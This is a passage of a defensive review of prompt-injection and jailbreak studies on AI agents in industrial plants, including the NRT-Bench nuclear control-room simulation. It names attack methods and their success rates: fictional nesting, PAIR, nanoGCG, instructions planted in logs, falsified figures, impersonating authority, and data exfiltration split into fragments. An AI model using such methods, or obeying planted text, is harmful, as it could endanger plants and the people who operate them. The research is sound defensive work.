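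Its successor, described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), runs a light check on every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computing power. This takes a fortieth of the computing power of running the second classifier on everything. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. At a plant with 10,000 legitimate messages a day, that rate would mean five false blocks a day. Red teams attacked the system for more than 1,700 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

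This is strong evidence that a well-funded filter can survive adaptive attack, and it qualifies the results of Nasr and colleagues, whose four filters were smaller and had a less clearly defined task. But it transfers poorly to plant commands, because instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful in any context. An attacker can disguise the question, but a useful answer has to contain the chemistry, which a classifier can learn to recognise.

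By contrast, whether a flow of 70 cubic metres an hour is harmful depends on the tank's level, so no set of examples could train a classifier to identify harmful cases from the words alone.

The attacker's task is also easier at a plant. Preventing universal jailbreaks is worthwhile for weapons because someone making one needs answers to many questions, but an attacker at a plant may need only one bad setpoint to get through. A plant could still use this kind of filter for a narrow purpose, such as keeping an assistant from disclosing network passwords or product recipes.

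### Stacking text defences

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether several defences together protect an agent better than one. It evaluated 13 defences in 65 combinations of one to four, using Gemini 2.5 Flash on AgentDojo. The undefended agent completed 80.0% of its tasks when it was not under attack, and fixed attacks against it succeeded 13.3% of the time.

One stack of four defences reduced attack success to zero, but the agent completed only 2 of its 40 tasks (5.0%). The stack combined markers around untrusted text, PromptArmor, a check on proposed tool calls and a cleaner that removes command-like text. An agent that does almost nothing is hard to misuse, so a low attack success rate means little without the task completion rate.

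Chen and colleagues traced 30 of the 38 failures to interactions between the defences. For instance, the cleaner could delete the sentence that the check on tool calls needed as evidence that the user wanted the action. After repairs to the handovers between defences, the stack completed 35.0% of its tasks.

A smaller stack, which combined markers with a tool filter, did better. The filter has the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any untrusted text, then removes the rest. With this pair, the agent completed 77.5% of tasks, and the defences let through 0.4% of fixed attacks. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each stack, both the pair and the stack of four let through 8.0%, so the two extra defences added no protection against tailored attacks.

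Nasr and colleagues also found that adaptive attacks got past combinations of filters, and they conclude that stacking filters does not solve the underlying problem. The 8% success rate in Chen's study is hard to compare with the 90% rate because Chen's attackers had far less opportunity to search. The automated ones had at most five attempts per task. Both studies' results are consistent with using filters as a low-overhead way to stop careless attackers, as Nasr and colleagues recommend.

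### Separating instructions from data

The defences above mostly depend on a model judging text correctly. An architectural defence instead limits what an agent can do after hostile text has misled a model. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which does this by keeping the planning model away from text that might be hostile.

Suppose an operator asks an assistant to read a work order and set the pump to the flow it specifies. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

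1. A planning model sees the operator's request but not the work order. It writes a short program that opens the order, extracts the flow and sets the pump.
2. A second model reads the work order and returns the flow. It has no tools, so it cannot act on anything else in the document.
3. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and records where each value came from. The flow of 70 carries a label showing that it came from the work order.
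4. Before each tool call, the software checks the call and its labels against a policy. The policy might allow the assistant to read any order but require an operator's approval for a setpoint taken from a document.

If the attacker has added a sentence to the order asking the assistant to open a bypass valve as well, the assistant does not open it, because the program has no such step and the order cannot add one. This protection does not depend on recognising the sentence as an attack, so it avoids the weakness that adaptive attackers exploit in filters. It also keeps the final check in ordinary code, much like a reference monitor.

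On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, against 84% for an undefended agent. The engineering work is a bigger drawback than this drop in completed tasks. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) points out that using CaMeL requires rebuilding an existing agent around its program runner and writing the policies.

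The scheme does not fit tasks whose plan depends on what the agent reads, such as an operator's instruction to "do what the work order says". Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found that existing benchmarks largely leave out such tasks, which makes defences that cut the agent off from what it reads look better than they are. They built a benchmark that includes these tasks and tested eight defences on it. None combined trustworthiness, usefulness and speed. Defences that controlled the agent's actions sometimes tripled the computation or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex work.

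The scheme also does not stop an attacker from manipulating the value itself. The attacker in the example does not need to add a step, because the operator asked for the flow in the work order. The order lists 70, and CaMeL passes 70 to the pump unless a policy blocks it. The label records where the number came from, but not whether the tank has room for that flow.

### Privilege rules for tools

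A simpler approach leaves the agent unchanged and restricts how it can use its tools. Progent, by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), provides a small language for writing these restrictions as rules. Each rule specifies a tool, conditions on its inputs, and whether to allow or refuse the call. A gate checks every call against the rules. For the tampered work order, a rule might let the assistant set one particular pump's flow to between 30 and 50 cubic metres an hour, and refuse any change to other equipment. The gate would then refuse the proposed flow of 70, however the attacker had worded the order.

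Progent's developers reported that it reduced task completion on AgentDojo only slightly. That result depends on good rules, and Yin and colleagues note that accurate rules are hard to write for varied work. They are easier to write for plants than for offices, because engineers already know the normal range of most pumps and valves.

Cruder restrictions reduce task completion more. The tool filter that did well in Chen's pair was also tested on its own in the comparison by Wang, Chen and colleagues. Fixed attacks succeeded at most 6.9% of the time against it, but the share of tasks completed fell from 81.4% to 68.0%, because the need for another tool sometimes becomes clear only halfway through a task.

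A privilege rule with a fixed range has the same weakness as the typed command interface described earlier. The rule above allows a flow of 50 cubic metres an hour at any time, even if the plant has stopped drawing from the tank. In that case, the tank would go from 60 cubic metres to its limit of 100 in 48 minutes. Narrowing the range would reduce this risk but block more legitimate changes.

### Enforcement in the network and the operating system

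Restrictions can also be placed further from the agent, in the network or the operating system of its host computer. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, compared such controls directly with prompt rules and a keyword filter. Their agent, which ran on a small model with about 7 billion parameters, summarised web pages. The attacker hid instructions in a page, telling the agent to send secret data to an outside address.

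With no defence in place, the agent contacted the attacker's address in 88% of 480 runs. In 95% of these successful attacks, its final reply to the user looked harmless. A filter on the reply would have missed nearly all of them, because the damage occurred in a tool call. Lan and colleagues then ran one form of the attack 30 times against each defence.

| Defence | What it does | Runs in which data got out |
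|---|---|---|
| None | | 100% |
| Markers | Labels web text as untrusted data | 100% |
| Prompt rule | Tells the model never to follow instructions from web pages | 67% |
| Prompt rule and markers | Both of the above | 57% |
| Keyword filter | Blocks outgoing addresses that contain words such as "password" | 0% |
| Domain allowlist | Blocks requests to any site not on a short list | 0% |

The network allowlist gave the clearest result. The attack made the agent try to send the data in all 30 runs, and the allowlist blocked every attempt. With only 30 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, but there is good reason to expect a lower rate because the allowlist checks the address against a list, regardless of the model's reasoning.

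The keyword filter's result of zero is harder to interpret, because the filter found something to block in only 23% of runs. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes rewrote the secret without the keywords, but those requests should then have got past the filter, and none did. In other runs, the attacker had the agent split the secret into four pieces and send them separately. This made the attack less reliable, but it also cut the share of first requests containing recognisable secret data from 97% to 26%. A keyword filter would have difficulty detecting fragments a few letters long, whereas an allowlist would block them regardless of their content.

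An allowlist fails if the attacker controls a site on it or finds a permitted site that forwards requests elsewhere. It also blocks legitimate work that needs an unlisted site. Lan and colleagues did not report how many ordinary tasks each defence would have prevented, so their comparison covers only protection. In a plant, the equivalent measure would let the assistant's computer connect to nothing on the control network except the gate. This would block the assistant's direct routes to PLCs, and the gate would check its commands.

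Controls in the operating system can be more selective. Programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. Kashyap and colleagues built Argus, which monitors these requests and compares them with the task the user gave the agent. It uses fixed rules for common cases and semantic analysis for doubtful ones. If a request does not belong to the task, Argus stops only the process that made it and reports this to the agent, which can then look for another way to finish.

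In 126 attack runs with four recent models, Argus blocked an average of 74.1% of attacks, ranging from 61.1% to 100% depending on the model. The agents lost little usefulness on ordinary tasks, keeping between 96.8% and 98.4% of it, but about a quarter of the attacks were not blocked. Matching an action to a user's intention requires judgement, which brings back some of the errors that a plain list avoids. The kernel also has little information about what a plant command means, because a safe setpoint and a dangerous one are both a few bytes sent over a permitted connection.

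### When the permitted command does the damage

Leong tested this limit with a monitor outside the model. The monitor accepted an instruction only if it carried a valid digital signature, and it allowed deletions only inside a folder named in a permission token. It rejected all 750 instructions that were forged, altered, replayed or unsigned. It also stopped 83 attempts to delete files outside the permitted folder, including 34 that used a link to disguise the real location. Leong describes the test as a check that the code works as designed, because the attackers did not adapt.

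The monitor did much worse when the request came from an agent with a valid token. Such an agent caused deletions inside the permitted folder in 31 of 42 trials. The signature was genuine and the folder was permitted, so the monitor had no basis for blocking the request.

A plant that lets its assistant change a pump's setpoint is in the same position. A consequence gate would at least catch a permitted flow that was about to overfill the tank.

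## Red-team studies of assistants that advise operators

Many plant assistants issue no commands for a gate to check. They answer questions, summarise logs or draft documents, and a person decides what to do next. If an operator acts on incorrect text, the command comes from an authorised person at an ordinary control screen, where limits on the assistant's tools have no effect. In four red-team studies published in 2026, researchers tried to corrupt such text.

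### When the user is the attacker

Power companies in North America must follow reliability standards set by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). In *Evaluating Jailbreaking Vulnerabilities in LLMs Deployed as Assistants for Smart Grid Operations*, Hammadia, Rea and colleagues (2026) tested whether a user could get an assistant to give advice that breaks those standards. They drew scenarios from nine standards on emergency operations, transmission and critical infrastructure protection, and tried three jailbreak methods on three models.

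The attacks succeeded in 33.1% of trials overall, with rates of 55.04% on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, 44.34% on GPT-4o mini and zero on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The most effective method, DeepInception, sets the request inside layers of fiction and succeeded 63.17% of the time. If each method made up a third of the trials on every model, DeepInception must have succeeded about 95% of the time on the Gemini and GPT models.

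On the same assumption, the two simpler methods succeeded about 18% of the time on average. After Hammadia and colleagues refined the malicious wording, those methods succeeded 30.6% of the time in a follow-up run, which suggests that a modest rewrite can make a weak attack much stronger.

Claude's 0% applies only to these methods, and a model that refused every question about grid rules would also score 0%. The models were also old when the study appeared in April 2026. Anthropic had retired Claude 3.5 Haiku from its own platforms two months earlier, according to its *Model deprecations* page. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite in June, and OpenAI will withdraw GPT-4o mini in January 2027. The rates are therefore a poor guide to the models a utility would buy today. The spread between models is more useful because it shows how much the choice of model can matter.

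Hammadia and colleagues assume that the attacker is an authorised user, such as an operator. A hostile operator can already break a reliability standard without an assistant, so the assistant adds danger mainly by helping with breaches the operator would not otherwise know how to commit. The study measures how reliably a model refuses, not how easily an outsider could mislead an honest operator.

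*Red Teaming an Industrial Maintenance Chatbot using PAIR and nanoGCG* (Hayashi, Pagliuso Neto and colleagues, presented at a Brazilian security conference in 2026) studies an unnamed industrial company's chatbot, which lets technicians search technical documents and maintenance history. The researchers and the company chose 15 malicious goals together. Seven concerned sabotage by an insider, such as making a furnace fail or falsifying maintenance records. Six sought confidential information, including the blind spots of security cameras, and two sought personal data.

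In the first experiment, which used the PAIR method, a language model wrote an attack, read the chatbot's reply and revised the attack. It made three attempts at each goal, or 45 in all. The same model also scored each reply from 1 (harmless) to 10 (a complete violation).

| Score that counts as success | Successful attempts, of 45 | Goals reached at least once, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 6 (13.33%) | 6 (40%) |
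| 7 or more | 3 (6.67%) | 3 (20%) |
| 10 | 1 (2.22%) | 1 (6.67%) |

Repetition alone could explain most of the difference between the two columns, which Hayashi and colleagues take as a sign that revising the attack helped. Three independent attempts at a goal, each with a 13.33% chance of success, would reach it about 35% of the time (1 − 0.8667³). That is roughly five goals out of 15, and the attacker reached six.

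The target was Llama 3.3 70B, an open model playing the part of the company's chatbot. The study leaves tests of a system connected to company records for later work. The only reply to score 10 was a performance review of a fictional employee, which the attacker requested under the pretext of researching personnel management. The reply broke the privacy policy but revealed nothing about a real person.

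### Plain requests and untested filters

The second experiment used nanoGCG, which needs access to a model's weights. It computes a string of characters to add to a request so that the model is more likely to begin its reply by agreeing to it. Hayashi and colleagues ran it on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and counted scores of 7 or more as successes.

Each model gave compromised answers to seven of the 15 requests (46.67%) with no attack technique. Adding the computed string raised Llama's total to eight and cut Mistral's to three. The 46.67% can't be reliably compared with the 20% in the first experiment at the same threshold, because the small models had no standing instructions for an industrial role and a different judge scored them. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, so one of the two models was scoring its own answers. Still, a plant that installs a small open model without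 modification should expect it to answer some dangerous questions even when the user makes no attempt to bypass its safeguards.

Hayashi and colleagues recommend strong standing instructions and filters on input and output, but they tested neither. An ordinary filter might well catch a plain request for help wrecking a furnace. They point out that a filter can detect nanoGCG's strings, which look nothing like normal writing. PAIR's prompts, by contrast, read as coherent requests that an unskilled user could repeat. The filter would therefore be best at stopping nanoGCG, the attack that gained least. In the adaptive tests on general-purpose agents, most attacks got past the filters, which is further reason to doubt them.

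*NetInjectBench* (2026) similarly found that, for agents that manage computer networks, defensive prompts and a second model acting as judge reduced unsafe actions but did not eliminate them. A gate that checked each action's metadata blocked every unsafe action, provided that the attacker could not tamper with the metadata. Such a gate would not work for an assistant that only gives advice, because the assistant takes no actions for it to check.

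### Instructions hidden in logs

An outsider without an account can still pass instructions to an assistant through the records it reads. Security staff use language models to sort and summarise logs of network activity, and attackers control some of the text in those logs, such as the web addresses they request and the usernames they try. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) placed instructions in these fields and gave the logs to GPT-4o mini, which had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The study counted an injection as successful if the model labelled an attack harmless, omitted it or played it down in a summary, or advised against acting on it.

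The red team tried four families of attack: direct orders to ignore earlier instructions, false claims of authority, forged formatting that imitated the end of the log, and text made to look encoded. The basic defence marked every field as untrusted data. One stronger version added a keyword filter, and another added a fixed set of permitted answers. Each combination covered 120 malicious entries.

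| Defence | Average success, all families and tasks | Best family against labels | Best family against summaries | Best family against recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6% | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Marking | 17.3% | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| Marking and keyword filter | 13.2% | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| Marking and fixed answers | 11.8% | 33% | 38% | 20% |

The average attack success rate fell from 26.6% to 11.8%. That average includes blunt orders and fake encoding, which almost always failed, so a sensible attacker would drop them. An attacker who used the most successful attack family for each task would have succeeded 68% of the time with no defence, 26% with the keyword filter and 30% with fixed answers.

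Adding a defence did not always help. False claims of authority got past marking alone in 15% of labelling trials and past marking with fixed answers in 33%. With the keyword filter the rate was 22%, which is within the margin of error of the rate for marking alone. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that when the model has to choose from fixed answers, the false authority can tip it towards "harmless". Their attacker never revised a text after seeing the result.

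How far these results apply to a plant depends on who can write in its logs. They apply fairly directly to the logs of a plant's firewalls and remote-access servers, which record text from outside in the same way. In the chemical plant described in *OperAItor* (2026), by contrast, a process alarm becomes active when a measurement crosses a set threshold, so an attacker who raised the pressure could trigger an alarm but could not write text in it.

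Free text can still enter alongside the alarms, in operators' comments, shift notes or descriptions of equipment. An attacker would usually need inside access or a tampered file to add malicious text there, so the 11.8% average is not an estimate for alarm logs. The weakness in summaries may apply more closely, because control-room assistants also summarise alarms.

A misleading summary does not necessarily disable the plant's protection. In the design *OperAItor* describes, alarms sound before the process reaches the limits at which automatic interlocks act. Hiding an alarm would leave the operator less time to respond, but the interlock would still trip.

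### False figures in industrial documents

An attacker can also give a model a false fact. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested five models on turning synthetic industrial documents into standard records. The six tasks included summarising hazards from safety data sheets and drafting work orders from sensor logs and technicians' notes. Injections succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%).

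Three small open models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, raised that average, with attack success rates between 83.8% and 89.7%. Attacks succeeded against GPT-4o in 55.8% of trials and against a Claude Sonnet model in only 10.7%. The paper calls the Claude model version 4.6 in one place and version 5 in others.

Falsification, in which the injected text replaces a true value with a false one, was the most successful attack on every task. It worked in 97% of trials on work orders. By model, it worked in every trial on GPT-4o and in 45% of trials on Claude, though Claude resisted every other kind of injection at least 95% of the time. Watson and colleagues suggest that a false correction resembles normal use, since people often tell a model that a figure is wrong.

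This adds industrial evidence because it shows how a tampered work order like the one in the tank example could arise. The attacker alters a technician's note, and the assistant copies the false figure into a new work order. An input filter would find no hostile instruction in that order, whether a person or another model reads it next. Watson and colleagues recommend checking important values against several sources, which would catch the false figure unless the attacker had altered those sources too.

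The 65.1% success rate probably overstates what an outside supplier could achieve, since a supplier normally controls only the document. Injections inside documents succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for those added to the end of the prompt. The study tested no defences, and real documents are likely to be messier than the synthetic ones it used.

### What a score for text can measure

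Watson and colleagues scored the outputs by searching for known markers of each injection. This does not depend on a judge's opinion, but it can misclassify warnings. In one procurement task, Claude reported an attempt to change a price to one cent and used the correct price. A simple search for the false price would count that warning as a success for the attacker. In another case, Claude flagged a confidential reference number as suspicious but leaked it by quoting it in the warning.

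A language model acting as judge can make larger errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with 6,642 human-checked labels for answers from models under attack, and found that on average the judges did only slightly better than chance. They had looked far more reliable in earlier tests, but attacks change how a model writes, and this made the judges less accurate. They inflated the reported success of many attacks by marking harmless answers as harmful.

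PAIR was one of the attacks in that comparison. The judge in the Brazilian study was not among the four, so its error rate could be higher or lower. With so few cases, if the judge wrongly counted two of the six successes, the share of goals reached would fall from 40% to 27%. Hayashi and colleagues plan to check the scores against human ratings. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) sets out one procedure, from experimental design to grading, to make later results easier to compare.

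Even with human judges, ratings of an assistant's text would not reliably indicate whether following its advice would cause physical harm. Human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether a model had complied, even if its instructions would have failed in practice. By that standard, a reply about sabotaging a furnace counts as harmful even if the steps would have no effect. A judge might also rate the dangerous setpoint in the tank example as safe if the assistant recommended it politely.

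Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, propose judging an assistant by the action it recommends. Their software records the action, the evidence for it and the assistant's authority, then checks them against a profile of the plant and predicts the physical effect. An assistant could correctly diagnose a loss of cooling in a reactor and still fail if its remedy relied on a suspect flow reading or would take effect too late. One with an incomplete diagnosis could pass by advising the operator to wait and verify. The first release covers one reactor and one distillation column. *NRT-Bench* (2026) uses a simulated control room and counts an attack as successful only if the plant loses a safety function.

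### The operator as the last check

None of the four red-team studies showed the corrupted text to an operator. An experienced operator might notice an absurd setpoint, but an omission is harder to spot. Forged formatting corrupted 96% of the undefended log summaries. These summaries omitted the attack, played it down or stated that nobody needed to act, but never explicitly labelled it harmless. A reviewer who saw only the summary would have little reason to question it, and over-reliance on AI advice would make an omission even easier to miss.

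Reviewers do better if they can check the source. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) warns that a summary is unsafe to act on if nobody can trace it to log lines and timestamps. Pandey and Bhujang would require the model to cite the specific fields behind any verdict that an entry is harmless. Following those citations takes up some of the time the summary is meant to save.

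The value of human review therefore depends on how often operators catch the error. Suppose an attack corrupts 38% of summaries, the highest rate against fixed answers in the log study. Operators would then act on a corrupted summary 3.8% of the time if they catch nine in ten of them, and 34% of the time if they catch only one in ten.

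## A simulated nuclear control room with ten guardrail layers

None of the red-team studies of advisory assistants could show whether bad advice would have harmed a plant. NRT-Bench, a benchmark released in June 2026, tests this in simulation. A team of language-model agents runs a nuclear control room while an attacker sends the agents messages, and an attack succeeds only if the plant loses a safety function. NRT-Bench measures how much defences help by comparing runs with and without a stack of guardrails, and with and without a safety advisor.

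### The plant, the team and the attacker

The simulator tracks 14 measurements, such as reactor power and the pressure of the cooling water, and 11 subsystems, such as the turbine and the emergency diesel generator. Five agents with different roles operate the plant. Each role could have its own model, but in the published experiments all five ran on the same one.

At every time step, software checks six critical safety functions: control of the nuclear reaction, removal of heat from the core, a heat sink to carry that heat away, an intact cooling circuit, an intact containment, and control of radioactivity. It rates each function as intact, degraded or lost. The run ends as soon as the plant loses one, and the software attributes the loss to the message that caused it.

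The attacker is another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which can write to the team over four message channels. A session lasts at most ten turns, and the attacker receives feedback after each one. There are four types of attack: impersonating someone in authority, escalating gradually, claiming urgency, and trying to extract the agents' standing instructions.

The experiments used two starting conditions. In one, the plant runs steadily at full power. In the other, a small leak opens in the cooling circuit after 30 time steps and sets off a series of alarms. The operators should then authorise safety injection, which pumps water into the circuit. An attacker can therefore do harm by delaying the team as well as by prompting a bad command.

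### A fixed classifier and the layers above it

Each action an agent proposes first goes to a fixed classifier, which is ordinary code. The classifier assigns the action one of six levels of required authority or rejects it outright, based on the type of action, whether the target is safety equipment, and whether the plant is in normal, abnormal or emergency mode. For example, a minor adjustment to the backup feedwater system needs level 2 authority in normal operation and level 4 in an emergency. The classifier always rejects actions that would bypass a safety system, edit a written procedure or silence an alarm on a forbidden list.

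Because the classifier does not use the wording of messages, an attacker cannot get a major action classified as routine through clever phrasing. The classifier and a set of fixed rules that stands in for a human approver stayed on in every run, so even the runs without guardrails had some protection in code.

The benchmark adds ten optional layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Checks whether the sender's role allows an action at that level of authority |
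| 2 | Requires two parties to agree to high-level actions |
| 3 | Gives the safety advisor an independent veto |
| 4 | Checks the origin of messages against a list of approved signatures |
| 5 | Requires an action to cite a written procedure |
| 6 | Requires disclosure when someone uses urgency to push for escalation |
| 7 | Blocks, in code, the silencing of forbidden alarms and the bypassing of safety systems |
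| 8 | Limits the rate of messages from each sender |
| 9 | Prevents changes to procedure documents |
| 10 | Turns on all the other layers together |

The tenth layer is only a switch for the others, so the stack has nine distinct layers. Layers 7 and 9 add little because they cover actions that the fixed classifier already refuses, and the two-party rule offers limited protection if both parties are agents running on the same model. None of the nine is a consequence gate, which would predict how an action would affect the reactor's temperature or pressure. The main experiments turned all the layers on or off together, so they cannot show which layer helped.

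### Why the loss of a safety function is a better measure

When researchers score attacks by the text a model produces, the choice of judge can change which model looks safer. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automatic evaluators the same 1,040 answers from two models under attack. One evaluator gave a success rate of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another gave 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. A human annotator found little difference between the models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a larger reversal. Under a rule-based judge, one attack succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but under a ChatGPT judge the rates were 64% and 36%.

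*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that the judges' mistakes described earlier matter most when an attack keeps generating answers until a judge marks one as harmful. NRT-Bench avoids these mistakes because it measures success without a judge.

This measure counts an attack as failed if it leaves a safety function degraded, even though a real operator would treat that as a serious event. Agents also make mistakes when nobody attacks them. *Failure Modes in LLM Agents for Safety-Critical Procedural Control* tested agents on a 26-step procedure for restarting a reactor after a shutdown, with 100 trials of each design. The overall completion rate was 66% for a single agent and 78% for a team. NRT-Bench attributes each loss to a message, but its results tables do not include a failure rate for the same scenarios without an attacker. That missing rate matters most in the leak scenario, where the leak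 itself degrades a safety function.

The simulator is also abstract, updating its measurements by fixed rules without modelling reactor physics in detail. A lost safety function shows that the attacker misled the team into unsafe decisions, but not that a real reactor would have suffered damage.

### Attacks written afresh for two models

The larger experiment compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It tested each model in all eight combinations of starting condition (two options), guardrails (on or off) and advisor (present or absent). Each model faced 72 sessions per combination, except for a few sessions spoiled by simulator errors, and the attacker generated new messages for each model. Attacks succeeded in 23.7% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 37.5% against Claude Haiku 4.5.

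Attacks that impersonated authority succeeded most often, 37.8% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 54.2% against Claude. Attempts to extract instructions succeeded least often, at 9.0% and 10.6% respectively. Almost all successful attacks took no more than three turns, so cutting sessions from ten turns to five would probably give little protection.

Gradual escalation succeeded 29.2% and 50.3% of the time. It is hard to detect because each message can look harmless on its own. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested a monitor that adds up signs of danger over a whole conversation between a user and a chat model. The monitor raised no alarm in 87.9% of successful jailbreaks.

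### What the guardrails changed

The table shows the attack success rate in each combination.

| Starting condition and advisor | GPT-5.4-mini, no guardrails | GPT-5.4-mini, all guardrails | Claude Haiku 4.5, no guardrails | Claude Haiku 4.5, all guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady operation, with advisor | 18.1% | 1.4% | 33.3% | 43.1% |
| Steady operation, no advisor | 26.4% | 20.8% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
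| Leak, with advisor | 40.3% | 29.2% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Leak, no advisor | 23.6% | 29.2% | 40.8% | 44.4% |

For GPT-5.4-mini, the success rate fell in three of the four comparisons and rose in one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose in two, fell in one and stayed the same in one.

In the benchmark's results table, the guardrails help each model in some configurations and harm it in others. This contradicts the developers' conclusion that the direction of the effect depends on the model, not on the configuration. Part of the confusion comes from a mislabelled comparison. With the guardrails in the leak scenario, GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell by 11.1 points when the advisor was present and rose by 5.6 points when it was absent, but the developers report the 11.1-point reduction as the result without the advisor.

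Most of the changes could also be due to chance. With 72 sessions in each cell, two rates near 30% can differ by up to 15 points by chance. The margin is probably wider here, because the 72 sessions consist of 36 groups of attack strategies with two trials each. Only the drop from 18.1% to 1.4%, or from 13 successful attacks to one, is clearly too large to be due to chance.

Averaged over all combinations, the guardrails lowered the rate for GPT-5.4-mini from 27.1% to 20.2% and raised it for Claude from 36.4% to 38.5%. Excluding the combination with the one large drop, the GPT-5.4-mini averages would be about 30% without guardrails and 26% with them. The results support a large benefit for GPT-5.4-mini in steady operation with the advisor. The effect elsewhere is uncertain, and the evidence is too weak to show that the guardrails harmed Claude.

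The developers suggest that the guardrails react only to structured output, such as a request for an action or a citation of a procedure. They also suggest that Claude's agents wrote more of their harmful turns as ordinary prose, which bypassed the fixed classifier. This could explain why the guardrails did little for Claude, but not why they would make attacks more successful. It would also point to a fault in the interface. A reference monitor has to check every action, and equipment that accepts only structured commands would ignore prose.

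Tests on chat models give firmer evidence that a defence can make one model safer and another less safe. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often six open models answered unsafe requests under 11 defences. PriorityGoal, which relies on safety instructions in the prompt, cut the rate from 18.1% to 7.5% on a DeepSeek model but raised it from 7.5% to 25.6% on a Llama model. Pratap and colleagues found that a defence that randomly changes characters in the prompt can also make attacks succeed more often.

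Some defences vary less. Self-Defend, in which a model examines a request before answering it, lowered the rate on all six models that Zhang and colleagues tested. However, on Google's Gemma 2, it could also fully refuse more than half of the harmless prompts in a test that uses sensitive wording. A plant should therefore measure both protection and false blocks on the model it plans to use, and measure them again when it changes the model.

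### A language model as safety advisor

The safety advisor is a language-model agent that serves as an additional check on the team's decisions. The developers consider its effect more important than that of the guardrails. In steady operation with all guardrails on, adding the advisor reduced attack success against GPT-5.4-mini from 20.8% to 1.4%, but increased it against Claude from 33.3% to 43.1%. In the logs, Claude's advisor approved many requests from impersonators, of a kind that the GPT-5.4-mini advisor vetoed.

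In the other three combinations, however, the advisor lowered the success rate for Claude by 4.9 to 11.1 points. For GPT-5.4-mini, it lowered the rate in one and made no difference in another. In the third, the leak scenario without guardrails, the rate rose from 23.6% to 40.3%. Averaged over all four combinations, the advisor lowered the success rate by about three points for each model, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

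The contrast between 1.4% and 43.1% needs particular caution. The developers say in one passage that the attacks were identical, but elsewhere explain that the attacker generated new messages for each model. The gap therefore reflects both the models' resistance and chance differences in the attacker's messages. The developers also used only one random seed and recommend repeating the test before relying on the largest differences.

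An advisor that runs on the same model as the team may accept the same false claims. Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) tested a similar arrangement for chat models in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*. Their defence marks the user's text as data, adds a safety reminder, and then has the model review its own answer without seeing the conversation. An attacker with ten attempts still succeeded on 45.0% of harmful tasks against Qwen2.5-7B and 11.7% against Llama 3.1 8B.

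With fixed attacks on Qwen, the two input defences together let through 18.3%, only two points less than one of them alone. Adding the review cut this to 9.7%. The review's benefit depends on how well the model recognises harm in its own work. An advisor running on a different model might catch more, but NRT-Bench did not test one.

### The same 149 sessions against four models

To compare models under equal conditions, the developers sent each team the same messages in the same order from 149 recorded sessions. They added two open models, Google's Gemma 4 26B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B. Attacks succeeded in 8.7% of sessions against Claude Haiku 4.5, 11.4% against both GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen, and 12.1% against Gemma. These rates correspond to 13 to 18 sessions per model, so the differences are too small to rank the models.

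Claude looks far safer in the replay than in the full experiment, where attacks against it succeeded 37.5% of the time. One likely reason is that recorded messages do not respond to what the team does. Attempts to escalate gradually within one session succeeded against Claude 56.2% of the time in the full experiment, but all 13 failed in the replay. The benchmark's abstract presents the replay results as evidence about adaptive attacks, although the replay did not adapt to any of the four models.

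The choice of sessions probably lowered the rates too. The developers kept only 217 of 574 recorded sessions and drew the 149 from those. They excluded sessions with fewer than three attacker messages, which would remove attacks that succeeded on the first or second message. The final set also contained no sessions from steady operation with both guardrails and the advisor, so the replay could not check the 1.4% result.

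### Whether the alarm lock explains the results

In the full experiment, attempts to mask alarms from the pressuriser, which controls the pressure of the cooling water, succeeded in 7.8% of sessions against GPT-5.4-mini and 14.1% against Claude. The developers attribute these low rates to layer 7, the hard-coded lock that intercepts forbidden attempts to silence alarms.

The replay gives reason to doubt this. The same kind of attack succeeded in seven of 18 sessions (38.9%) against Gemma, compared with 22.2% for Qwen, 11.1% for Claude and 5.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. A lock in code works the same way whichever model runs the team, so it cannot explain such different results. Half of the combinations in the full experiment also had the layer turned off, although the fixed classifier still refused to silence forbidden alarms. The pressuriser alarms may not have had this protection, since they do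 not appear in the partial list of forbidden alarms that the developers published.

Attempts to silence forbidden alarms, which the lock was designed to stop, were more successful in the full experiment, at 17.2% against GPT-5.4-mini and 42.2% against Claude. These rates don't show that the lock failed, because an attack counts as a success if the plant loses any safety function, even if the attacker was trying to do something else. The lock could have kept every forbidden alarm sounding while the same messages led the team to take another harmful action. A direct test would compare how many alarms the team silenced with the lock on and off.

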